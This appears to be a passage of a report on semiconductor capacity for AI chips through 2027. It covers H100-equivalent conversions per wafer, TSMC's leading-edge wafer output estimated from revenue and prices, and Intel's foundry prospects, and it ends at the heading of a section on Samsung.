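The last column is much less certain than the one before it. For the TPU v7 and Trainium3, the minimum assumes dies of the maximum size, 858 mm². Smaller dies would raise both figures. If TSMC's 3 nm processes had 0.2 defects per cm², a Rubin wafer would supply about 117 H100e instead of 170, still more than twice the figure for Blackwell. The table leaves out Rubin's small input and output dies.

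Even a minimum for the Ascend 950 would be a guess, because SMIC's defect density is also secret. If the chip used a single 830 mm² die and SMIC matched TSMC's yields, a wafer would supply about 19 H100e, half as much as a wafer of H100s. If each chip used two such dies, a wafer would supply about 10 H100e.

### Larger packages

A GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but a wafer of Blackwell dies provides only 1.2 times as much computing power as a wafer of H100 dies. Most of the gain per chip comes from putting two dies in the package, since each Blackwell die is only about 26% faster than an H100 die. Using two dies per package also halves the number of accelerators a wafer supplies. A package with four Blackwell dies would count as 5 H100e, but the wafer would still supply 48 H100e in total, or slightly less if larger packages failed more often in assembly.

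For this reason, the trend in speed per chip is a poor guide to future computing power per wafer. H100e per chip grows partly because designers put more silicon in each package, and a forecast that starts from wafers already includes that silicon.

Even Nvidia sometimes counts dies instead of packages. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, so the company had shipped three million packages.

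AMD's MI355X matches a GB200 in 8-bit speed with eight small compute dies, which sit on two larger dies that hold cache and input and output circuits. AMD orders the larger dies on a 6 nm process, which is outside the leading-edge boundary. The small dies also yield better. At 0.1 defects per cm², about 94% of them would be saleable, compared with 67% of Blackwell's compute dies. Together with the move to a 3 nm process, these differences let a leading-edge wafer supply about three times as many H100e in AMD's design as in Blackwell's. AMD does not publish the area of its compute dies, so the estimate of 154 H100e per wafer assumes 115 mm², roughly the size of those in the earlier MI300. At 100 mm² the wafer would supply 180 H100e, and at 130 mm² it would supply 134. Because the design stacks so many dies, packaging losses may exceed the 3% assumed here.

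### Transistors, architecture and precision

Nvidia's large dies have all been close to the maximum size since the A100 of 2020, the H100's predecessor, so comparing dies is nearly the same as comparing wafers. Nvidia's published transistor counts make it possible to split each gain in speed into the increase in transistors per die and the increase in work done per transistor.

| Generations | 8-bit speed per die | Transistors per die | 8-bit speed per transistor |
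|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | 1.5× | 2.1× |
| H100 to GB200 | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.0× |
| GB200 to Rubin | 3.5× | 1.6× | 2.2× |

The first factor comes mainly from the foundry's move to finer processes, which began for these chips with the A100 at 7 nm. A designer can also fit more transistors on the same process by giving more of the die to memory arrays.

Architecture accounts for most of the rest of the gain from the A100 to the H100. Each of the H100's cores does twice as many matrix operations per clock cycle, the chip has 22% more active cores, and its clock runs 30% faster. Multiplied together, these give the full factor of 3.2. (The extra cores depend on the extra transistors, so the two columns overlap a little.)

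Precision is the third source. A chip can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains that formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation. A circuit that multiplies two short numbers is much smaller than one that multiplies two long ones, so more of the smaller circuits fit in the same area. Short numbers also take up less room on the wires. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that an earlier change had an even larger effect. Moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices, made chips roughly ten times faster.

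H100e counts only 8-bit operations, so it misses some of these gains and exaggerates others. Blackwell doubled the top speed of each chip again by adding 4-bit arithmetic, and the B300 raised the 4-bit speed by another half, but neither change affects H100e. Rubin's 16-bit speed is 1.6 times that of a GB200, which matches its increase in transistors, while its 8-bit speed is 3.5 times as high. Nearly all of Rubin's gain per transistor therefore comes from devoting more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic, and a laboratory that still trained in 16 bits would get less than half of the improvement.

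This also makes it risky to extend the trend to later chips. Denser transistors speed up every kind of calculation, but each new process family has delivered only 1.5 or 1.6 times as many transistors per die. The larger gains came from redesigned circuits and from using fewer bits per number. Designers can't keep halving the number of bits, because a 4-bit number can already take only 16 values.

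### Converting by area

Some forecasters skip the count of accelerators and work with silicon area. They need the performance density, which is a chip's peak speed divided by the area of its compute dies. The H100 reaches 1,979 ÷ 814, or 2.4 trillion 8-bit operations per second per mm². Blackwell reaches 3.0, the MI355X 5.5 and Rubin 10.5. (US export rules use the same term for a related ratio that also multiplies by the number of bits.) The conversion is then

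$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{area of working compute dies} \times \text{performance density}}{1{,}979 \text{ trillion}}$$

A wafer of H100s has about 32,000 mm² of silicon in working accelerators. Multiplying that area by 2.43 trillion operations per second per mm², then dividing by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, gives 39 H100e, the same as before. The two methods always agree when the area includes only working dies, because the die area cancels out.

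A forecaster who applies the formula to the area of the whole wafer, 70,700 mm², gets 87 H100e, more than twice the right answer. Losses at the wafer's edge, from faulty dies and in packaging leave only 45% of the silicon in use. The same 45% applies to Blackwell and any other design with dies close to the maximum size, but not to designs with small dies. AMD's design would keep about 78% of the wafer, so applying 45% to it would give 88 H100e instead of 154.

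The area method is most useful for unannounced chips. A forecaster can assume a growth rate for performance density, as the compute forecast in *AI 2027* did, without guessing how many dies each package will hold. For chips with published ratings, counting accelerators is safer because the forecaster is less likely to forget the losses.

### Other units

Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to run models, and major laboratories also train with them. It argues that the choice of format usually doesn't matter much, because peak speed tends to double when the number of bits halves. That was true of the H100 and the B200, but not of the two chips that matter most for 2027. The GB300 is three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, and Rubin is more than four times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

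The table shows how the value of a GB300 depends on the unit. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so the 4-bit comparison uses its 8-bit speed.

| Unit | H100 | GB300 | GB300 relative to H100, per chip | Relative to H100, per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations (trillion per second) | 989 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 4-bit operations (trillion per second) | 1,979 | 15,000 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
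| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The number of H100s that one Rubin is equivalent to varies even more, from 4 in 16-bit operations to almost 18 in 4-bit operations (at Nvidia's rating for training). It is 8.8 in 8-bit operations and 6.6 in memory bandwidth.

The measure Epoch AI calls Total Processing Performance multiplies operations by bits in an attempt to put all formats on one scale. A GB300 scores 2.5 times as high as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic but 3.8 times as high in 4-bit arithmetic, so the answer still depends on the format. This probably explains why Epoch AI's 2026 forecast, which uses this unit, implies 3.9 H100e per GPU (23 million H100e from 5.9 million Nvidia GPUs), well above the GB300's 2.5. Early Rubin shipments could account for part of the difference, but credit for 4-bit speed could account for nearly all of it. A wafer forecast can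 be compared with Epoch AI's figure only if both are in the same unit.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, belongs in the table because many AI tasks leave the arithmetic circuits waiting for data. *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. The GB300 was an exception, since its bandwidth grew almost as much as its 8-bit speed. Bandwidth per logic wafer is only an accounting convenience, because the bandwidth comes mostly from the HBM stacks, which memory makers produce on separate wafers. Bandwidth can also diverge sharply from computing speed, as in the H20, which has 0.15 times the H100's 8-bit speed but 1.2 times its memory bandwidth.

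### The Inference Performance Index

Inference means running a trained model. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read a large part of the model from memory. If the chips process many requests together, the same read can serve all of them. But each request also needs memory for its own working record of the text so far, and these records grow very long for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. A chip with little memory can therefore serve only a few agents at once, however fast its arithmetic is.

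Jason Li's *Inference Performance Index* (Epoch AI, November 2026) proposed a measure that combines raw speed with memory and communication between chips, expressed in GB300 equivalents. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 scores about 25 times as high as an H100 on this index for the agent workloads that Epoch AI modelled. In 8-bit operations the ratio is 2.5. Per wafer, the GB300's advantage is about 12 times on the index and 1.2 times in 8-bit operations.

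Part of that advantage comes from the system around the chip rather than the wafer. The index gives a GPU in a GB300 NVL72 rack about 1.9 times the capacity of one in a B300 HGX server, although both contain the same silicon and the first has only a 10% higher speed rating. The rack links 72 GPUs closely enough to share one model, while the server links eight. Storage and software also affect output. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which WEKA and Nebius got 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour from the same eight B300s after adding a shared store for the agents' records. WEKA sells such storage, so it had a reason to pick a workload that benefits from it.

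Benchmark results show the same trend as the index. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Wccftech) lists 57.5 concurrent agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, so the ratio to the H100 might be even higher. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements, in which its next-generation Rubin systems processed up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 systems on agent workloads.

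These ratios depend heavily on the test conditions. In results published by MLCommons, a benchmarking group, a Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second when it served 1,536 requests at once, but each user received only 32 per second. With five requests, each user received 161 per second and the total fell to 804. If a benchmark requires a response speed that the older chip can barely reach, the newer chip will look dozens of times better. At a slower speed, the gap may shrink closer to the ratio of the chips' arithmetic speeds. The index avoids some of this variation by holding the workload fixed, but its result is still a modelled estimate for one kind of use.

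Li combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so inference capacity per H100e rose about 77%. A wafer forecast in H100e would miss that gain, so it probably understates how many agents 2027's chips will be able to run. It should be a better guide to training, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busier by processing many tokens at once.

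## How many leading-edge wafers will TSMC make by 2027?

TSMC shipped roughly 3.4 million leading-edge wafers in 2025 and will probably ship about 4.7 million in 2026 and 6.1 million in 2027. TSMC doesn't publish these numbers. It reports the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each process family, and outsiders divide that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In 2026 TSMC's revenue has grown faster than its capacity plausibly could, so part of the apparent growth in wafers probably reflects higher prices.

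### From revenue to wafers

TSMC's total revenue includes packaging, testing and mask-making as well as wafers. The split by process family applies only to the wafer part. The calculation is

$$\text{wafers} = \frac{\text{wafer revenue} \times \text{process family's share}}{\text{average price per wafer}}$$

Epoch AI uses a median wafer price of $20,000 at 3 nm, with a 90% range of $17,000 to $22,000. At 5 nm the median is $17,500 and the range is $16,000 to $19,000.

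In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC (2026) had total revenue of $33.73 billion. About $8.01 billion of it came from 3 nm wafers and $10.08 billion from the 5 nm family. The division gives

$$\frac{\$8.01\text{ billion}}{\$20{,}000} \approx 400{,}000 \qquad \frac{\$10.08\text{ billion}}{\$17{,}500} = 576{,}000$$

or about 976,000 wafers in the quarter and 325,000 a month. The same calculation for every quarter of 2024 and 2025 gives these annual totals:

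| Year | 3 nm wafers | 5 nm wafers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 712,000 | 1,533,000 | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | 1,278,000 | 2,168,000 | 3.4 million |

The total grew 53% in a year, and 3 nm output grew 79%. TSMC calculates the split from wafers it has shipped, so these figures are estimates of output and need no correction for idle machines. They cover every kind of chip, including phone and laptop processors.

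### How a wrong price distorts the count

If the assumed price is 10% too low, the estimated wafer count will be 11% too high. Epoch AI's price ranges alone give estimates from 3.2 to 3.9 million wafers for 2025.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has its own estimates of 3 nm shipments, which Epoch AI uses as a cross-check. They are lower in every quarter of 2025. Dividing TSMC's 3 nm revenue by SemiAnalysis's wafer counts gives the average price at which the two would agree:

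| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference | Price at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | −12% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | −6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | −10% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | −4% | $20,800 |

Over the year the gap is 7%, and an average price of about $21,600 would eliminate it. Epoch AI suspects that the gap comes from its assumption of a fixed price. TSMC sells several versions of its 3 nm process, and customers pay different amounts depending on their volumes and contracts, so the true average changes from quarter to quarter.

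There is no similar check for the 5 nm family, which supplied 63% of the wafers in 2025. Nvidia's recent chips use the 4 nm versions, for which Epoch AI has a separate median price of $18,500. If that price applied to the whole family, the 2025 count would fall by about 116,000 wafers.

If a forecaster's assumed wafer price is wrong by the same percentage every year, the estimated number of wafers will be wrong but its growth rate will be right. Missing a price change is worse for forecasting because it distorts the growth rate. Suppose TSMC ships 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each and a year later ships another 400,000 at $22,000. A forecaster who still divides revenue by $20,000 will estimate 440,000 wafers in the second year, which implies 10% growth that never happened. If the forecaster then projects that growth forward, the error compounds.

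### The 2026 results

Extending the series to 2026 requires a few more assumptions, including the share of TSMC's revenue that comes from wafers. Epoch AI's revenue figures imply that this share was 85% in the last quarter of 2025. It was 87% in the previous quarter, when total revenue was $33.10 billion (TSMC, 2025). The table below uses 85% throughout, and using 87% would raise every count by about 2%.

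Epoch AI gives no price for N2, TSMC's 2 nm process, so the table uses an assumed price of $30,000 per wafer, 50% more than for 3 nm. The fourth quarter isn't over, so its row uses the midpoint of TSMC's revenue guidance, $53.3 billion, and assumed wafer revenue shares of 12% for 2 nm, 34% for 3 nm and 25% for 5 nm, roughly in line with the trend.

| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | 2 nm wafers | 3 nm wafers | 5 nm wafers | Total |
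|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.9 billion | Not reported | 381,000 | 628,000 | 1,009,000 |
| Second | $40.2 billion | 34,000 | 513,000 | 644,000 | 1,191,000 |
| Third | $46.7 billion | 106,000 | 655,000 | 635,000 | 1,396,000 |
| Fourth (guidance) | $53.3 billion | 181,000 | 770,000 | 647,000 | 1,598,000 |
| Year | $176.1 billion | 321,000 | 2,319,000 | 2,554,000 | 5.2 million |

N2 was already in volume production in the first quarter, but TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gave no revenue share for it. N2 made up 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third. TSMC rounds these shares to whole percentages, so the 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, and rounding alone could put the second-quarter wafer count off by up to a sixth.

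Revenue also trails production while a new process is ramping up. TSMC's inventory rose to 80 days of sales in the first quarter and 87 in the second, and the company linked both increases to N2. Inventory fell to 82 days in the third quarter as shipments grew. Some of the N2 wafers that customers paid for in the summer had therefore been in production since the spring or earlier.

The N2 price has little effect on the total wafer count. At $25,000 a wafer, the year's N2 count would be 386,000 instead of 321,000, changing the total by about 1%.

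### Why 5.2 million is probably too high

The 3 nm figures in the table are doubtful. Assuming a fixed wafer price, 3 nm output rose 64% between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but TSMC opened no new 3 nm factory during that period. It converted some 5 nm machines to 3 nm work, but the table's 5 nm count also rose.

SemiAnalysis's forecast gives a rough ceiling on TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) put phone makers' share at 437,000 wafers. They expected AI infrastructure to take just under 60% of output and phones and ordinary computer processors to take most of the rest, with phones taking more than processors. Phones would then account for about 20% to 40% of output, which implies a total of 1.1 to 2.2 million wafers. The fixed-price count of 2.3 million is slightly above that range. This is weak evidence against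 the count on its own, because the forecast dates from March and TSMC may since have produced more wafers than SemiAnalysis expected.

TSMC's profits are also consistent with a rise in prices. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. A 12% price rise would produce that increase if costs per wafer stayed the same. TSMC attributes the increase to lower costs, fuller factories and, early in the year, a favourable exchange rate. But by the third quarter the expensive early stage of N2 was pulling the margin down, which makes the increase harder to explain by efficiency alone.

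The average wafer price can rise even if TSMC's list prices don't change. AI companies may pay more per wafer than Apple does under its long-running, high-volume contracts, and AI's share of 3 nm output has grown quickly. A reasonable guess for 2026 is an average price about 10% above Epoch AI's medians, which would reduce the estimated 3 nm count to 2.1 million wafers, just under the ceiling.

### Why supply can't respond quickly

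Production capacity, rather than demand, will probably limit TSMC's leading-edge wafer output in 2027. In July 2026, an analyst on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) said that he and his colleagues assumed demand for 3 nm and finer processes was 30–50% above supply, and asked whether the gap was larger. The chief executive, C. C. Wei, gave no number but called the gap "very big".

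Construction is the slowest step. Wei says a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. If TSMC broke ground today, the factory would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. TSMC's 2027 wafer output therefore depends on buildings it started around 2024 or 2025, before it knew how large AI demand would become. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. They identify cleanroom space, the dust-free floor area where the machines stand, as the main constraint. In March, they expected that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for two years.

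TSMC was also cautious about adding capacity. It normally stopped expanding a process once it had reached a planned size, and did not break that rule for 3 nm until 2026. It also discounts its customers' forecasts. Wei said he believed each customer's numbers, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive. TSMC now sends its own staff to check that data centres are being built and have power. This caution protects it from building too much, but slows its response when customers are right.

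Chipmaking equipment is the next constraint. In July, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks to expansion, but by October he described equipment supply as tight, according to the transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. ASML plans to expand production of its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines in 2028, too late to increase wafer output in 2027.

The schedule for new 3 nm factories shows how little of the expansion will arrive in time:

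| New 3 nm factory | Start of volume production | Likely effect on 2027 output |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first addition | First half of 2027 | Small, since the ramp takes a year or more |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 | Almost none |
| Tainan, second addition | First half of 2028 | None |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 | None |

TSMC announced the second Tainan addition in October 2026 (Evertiq, *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan*, 2026). In Arizona, its first factory has been in volume production since late 2024, and it is installing machines in the completed second building. According to a TSMC statement reproduced on SemiWiki, a third factory was under construction and a fourth was awaiting permits. In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion, but declined to give a timetable. Nearly all of Arizona's wafers in 2027 will still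 come from the first factory, though the site may matter a great deal by 2030.

TSMC can get some 3 nm wafers sooner from its existing factories, where it is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm production. This doesn't increase the number of leading-edge wafers, because 5 nm wafers also count as leading-edge. The total may fall slightly, since a 3 nm wafer generally needs more processing steps and so more machine time. The conversion still raises computing power, because a wafer of Rubin dies provides about 3.5 times as many H100e as a wafer of Blackwell dies.

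TSMC can make more wafers by running its factories above their rated capacity. Rated capacity is based on assumed machine speeds and maintenance stops, so a factory can exceed it by running machines faster or stopping them less often. TSMC also sends 3 nm wafers to other factories for some layers, which frees the busiest machines. Chiam and colleagues expected these measures to push 3 nm output above 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026. These gains are hard to repeat, because once TSMC has moved the layers and reduced the downtime, any further increase has to come from new machines.

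### What TSMC's plans imply for 2027

N2 has the most room to grow. TSMC reserves its land in Taiwan, near its research staff, for its newest process, and has been ramping up N2 at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. TechNode reported that five N2 factories would start their ramp in 2026. At its spring symposium, TSMC projected that capacity for the N2 family, which includes the later A16 process, would grow about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. When an analyst asked in July whether that still held, Wei replied "now is bigger". In October he said the family's annual capacity would more than double in 2027.

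At 70% growth a year, capacity would be 2.9 times as large in 2028 as in 2026, and doubling in 2027 would provide most of that increase. N2 shipments could triple in 2027 without contradicting TSMC's statement, which is about capacity, because in 2026 the factories were still ramping up and shipped far fewer N2 wafers than they had capacity for. Holding the pace assumed for the last quarter of 2026 would give about 725,000 N2 wafers in 2027, more than twice the 2026 figure.

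According to the analyst who cited the chart, it also showed combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity growing by an average of 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Epoch AI's counts rose 53% in 2025, though some of that may have come from fuller use of existing lines and some from higher prices. Either way, the five-year average and the factory schedule are both reasons to expect slower growth after 2025.

Capital spending is a looser guide. TSMC spent $101 billion from 2023 to 2025 and plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, of which 70–80% is for advanced processes. For 2027, 张 quotes forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. Wafer estimates shouldn't be scaled up in proportion, because part of the money pays for higher tool prices, which Wei gave as the second reason for the increase in the 2026 budget. Another part goes to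 A14, a process due in 2028, and to buildings that will stand empty until then.

The spending forecasts offer a rough check through revenue. Huang said in April that TSMC's revenue had been growing faster than its capital spending and that this should continue over the next several years. Spending of $75 billion in 2027 would be 21% above the midpoint of the 2026 plan. Revenue would also grow 21% if every quarter of 2027 matched the guidance for the end of 2026. So if spending reaches $75 billion and revenue grows faster than spending, output or prices must rise above their late-2026 level.

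SEMI (2025), the chip equipment industry's association, puts "advanced" capacity at 982,000 wafers a month in 2025, 1.16 million in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028. These headline figures include 7 nm capacity and cover every manufacturer. The 2025 figure comes to 11.8 million wafers a year, more than three times the estimate for TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output, so using it in the wafer equation would greatly inflate the forecast.

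The increases in SEMI's series are more useful than the levels, because little of the new capacity is likely to be for 7 nm. With steady growth between 2026 and 2028, industry capacity would be about 1.27 million wafers a month in 2027. That is 290,000 a month more than in 2025, or 3.5 million a year. If TSMC ships 6.1 million leading-edge wafers in 2027, that would be about 2.7 million more than in 2025, or roughly three quarters of the industry's increase. That share is plausible, since Epoch AI attributes about 90% of current leading-edge capacity to TSMC. SEMI published the outlook in June 2025, before TSMC raised its spending plans, so it is probably too low.

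SEMI also expects capacity at 2 nm and below to grow from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with TSMC's accounts, because TSMC reported no revenue share for N2 until the second quarter of 2026. SEMI may be counting lines that manufacturers were still equipping, and its total also includes other companies' lines. TSMC's revenue is therefore a safer basis for the N2 forecast.

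### Low, central and high counts

The estimates below are in millions of wafers.

| Case | 3 nm and 5 nm, 2026 | 2 nm, 2026 | Total, 2026 | 3 nm and 5 nm, 2027 | 2 nm, 2027 | Total, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.9 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Central | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| High | 4.9 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 7.3 |

Nearly all the uncertainty about 2026 comes from prices, since the revenue is mostly known. The high case keeps Epoch AI's 2025 prices. The central case raises the 3 nm and 5 nm prices by 10%, so the combined wafer count for those two families grows 29% over 2025. Applying TSMC's average capacity growth of 25% to the 2025 count gives nearly the same total, 4.6 million wafers including N2. The low case raises the 3 nm and 5 nm prices by 25% and assumes an N2 price of $35,000. A price rise that large in one year would be surprising, but this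 case also covers the possibility that the 2025 prices were too low. The combined 3 nm and 5 nm count then grows 13%, which may be all that TSMC could manage without a new 3 nm factory.

For 2027, the central case assumes that TSMC keeps making 3 nm and 5 nm wafers at its late-2026 pace, with the first new wafers from Tainan roughly replacing the 5 nm output lost to conversion. It also assumes that N2 output grows 70% between the fourth quarters of 2026 and 2027, the rate on TSMC's chart, which gives about a million N2 wafers over the year. At late-2026 prices, these wafers would bring TSMC's revenue growth to about 27%, somewhat above the 21% rise in capital spending that analysts expect on average.

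In the low case, N2 stays at its late-2026 pace, and 3 nm and 5 nm together fall slightly below theirs because conversion removes capacity faster than the new factory adds it. Late tool deliveries or a weaker fourth quarter of 2026 than guided could cause this.

The high case requires combined 3 nm and 5 nm output to grow another 25% from the highest estimate for 2026, and N2's quarterly output to double within the year. TSMC alone would add more wafers between 2025 and 2027 than SEMI expected from the whole industry. The factory schedule makes this unlikely, although Wei's comment that "now is bigger" suggests it is possible.

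None of the cases includes a major disruption in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these wafers. When conflict in the Middle East threatened gas supplies in April 2026, TSMC said the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May. The company expected no near-term interruption, but gas supplies secured only weeks ahead leave a thin margin for a forecast that depends on uninterrupted power.

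## How much can Intel, Samsung and SMIC add?

Intel, Samsung and SMIC will probably add about a million H100e together in 2027, nearly all from SMIC. The plausible range is half a million to just over three million. For comparison, Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026. Intel needs most of its wafers for its own processors, Samsung has few known accelerator orders, and Huawei, SMIC's main AI customer, can't get enough memory.

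| | Intel | Samsung | SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | Intel 3 and 18A now, 18A-P in 2027, 14A in 2028 | 4 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm | N+2 and N+3, both 7 nm-class |
| Wafers a month | 15,000 or 30,000 on 18A in mid-2026 | Perhaps 13,000 to 28,000 | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Reported yield | 70% on 18A, measure unspecified | None published | None published, reportedly poor for large dies |
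| AI customers | Microsoft for packaging; no confirmed accelerator wafers | Tesla, Nvidia (part unnamed) | Huawei; Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer |
| Accelerator output in 2026 | About zero | Unknown, probably small | 0.9 million H100e from Huawei, partly on TSMC dies |
| Accelerator output in 2027 | Zero, at most 0.4 million H100e | Zero to 1 million H100e | 0.5 to 2 million H100e, most likely 1 million |

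### Intel's wafers

Intel's most advanced process in volume production is 18A. In July 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that production had reached up to 15,000 wafers a month "at both sites". That could mean 15,000 in total or 15,000 at each site. DonanımHaber, in *Intel'in 18A üretim sürecinde kritik sorun çözüldü*, interprets it as 30,000 in total. The two readings give 180,000 or 360,000 wafers a year, which is 4% or 8% of TSMC's estimated leading-edge output for 2026.

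Intel's yield figure is just as ambiguous. On 18 November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that 18A yield was "now at 70%". He did not specify the measure, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). If he meant that 70% of 100 mm² dies, about the size of a small processor die, were flawless, Murphy's formula gives a defect density of 0.37 per cm², and only 10% of 830 mm² dies, the size Nvidia uses, would be flawless. If he meant 400 mm² dies, the defect density would be 0.09 per cm², about as good as TSMC's 5 nm process in 2020.

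Intel's finances suggest that its 18A process is still maturing. Tom's Hardware reported that in October 2025 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told analysts that 18A yields were good enough to ship products but too low for normal profit margins, and that they would reach industry standards in 2027. In *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, Hsiao (2026) reported that manufacturing had become cheaper but that work on programmes for outside customers was unfinished.

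Nearly all of these wafers go into Intel's own products. *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) lists foundry revenue of $6.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and removes $6.3 billion of sales between Intel's divisions from the company's total. Outside customers therefore paid the foundry roughly $400 million, or 6% of its revenue, and some of that was for packaging or older processes.

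Intel can't meet demand for its own processors, and its efforts to make more of them don't add accelerators. AI agents need many ordinary processors alongside accelerators. *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) attributes the shortfall to yield and production time on Intel 3, a shortage of the base material for Intel's packages, and an explosion that closed a factory in Israel. Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms Nova Lake will use advanced 18A-P node* reports that Intel is taking capacity from Panther Lake, a laptop processor made on 18A, to build more server processors.

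### Intel's outside orders

The customer that Tan announced in November will use 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. Intel began risk production, the trial stage before volume manufacturing, in June 2026. The customer's name and the size of the order are not public. 박 (2026) adds in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* that the production date is also undisclosed, so it is too early to judge what the contract is worth.

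The chip could as easily be a laptop processor as an accelerator. In October 2025, SemiWiki carried an unconfirmed report that Intel would make one of Microsoft's Maia accelerators on 18A. In June 2026, Mujtaba, in *Intel’s 18A-P Pulls in Apple’s Next M Chips*, relayed another unconfirmed report that Apple would use 18A-P for its computer chips. As of early December, neither Intel nor any customer had confirmed an order for accelerator wafers.

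Outside customers will also have to share 18A-P with Intel, which uses it for Nova Lake, its next desktop processor, and Diamond Rapids, a server processor. TweakTown's *Intel's 18A-P process node is now in risk production* (2026) expects Diamond Rapids in 2027. Intel is adding capacity at Fab 62 in Arizona, where Schilling's *Ausbau der Kapazität* reported in October that the first tools had arrived, but a factory at that stage usually needs more than a year to produce wafers in volume. Shilov's *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (2026) reports that some customers are considering equity investments or prepayments to secure future capacity. This suggests real demand, though probably for 2028 and later.

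The best estimate for Intel's accelerator output in 2027 is therefore zero, but a small order would still matter. If Intel made 10,000 wafers of a chip like Google's TPU v7 and matched TSMC's yields, those wafers would supply about 420,000 H100e. Under the pessimistic reading of Tan's 70%, they would supply about 160,000.

Intel may have a larger effect by taking work away from TSMC. Chiam and colleagues list Intel among TSMC's 3 nm customers, because TSMC makes silicon for Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake processors. Every thousand 3 nm wafers Intel stopped buying could supply about 170,000 H100e of Rubin chips, if Nvidia got the wafers and had enough memory for the chips. Apple would also free TSMC wafers if it moved a chip to Intel. In a forecast, these gains would raise the share of TSMC's wafers used for AI chips rather than Intel's output.

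Intel's 14A process, the successor to 18A, comes too late for 2027. Intel plans risk production of its own 14A products in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028. Zinsner said in August that 14A's defect density was falling faster than planned. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*, he was comparing 14A's progress with that of much older processes, and Intel may count defects differently now.

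### Intel's packaging business

Intel's packaging business has more AI customers than its wafer business. Its EMIB technology joins dies with small silicon bridges, as TSMC's CoWoS-L does. Intel offers packaging as a standalone service and will combine dies from any foundry, according to its page *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced technologies*.

On the day Tan announced the 18A-P customer, Microsoft became the first company to say publicly that it would use EMIB for its own data-centre chips. 박 points out that the two deals are separate. Chiam and colleagues report that Google and Amazon are also adopting EMIB, to varying degrees, for TPUs and Trainium chips.

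A wafer forecast should count an accelerator with TSMC dies in an Intel package under TSMC only, since counting it under Intel as well would double its contribution. Intel's packaging can raise world accelerator output only if TSMC has good dies waiting to be packaged.

### Samsung

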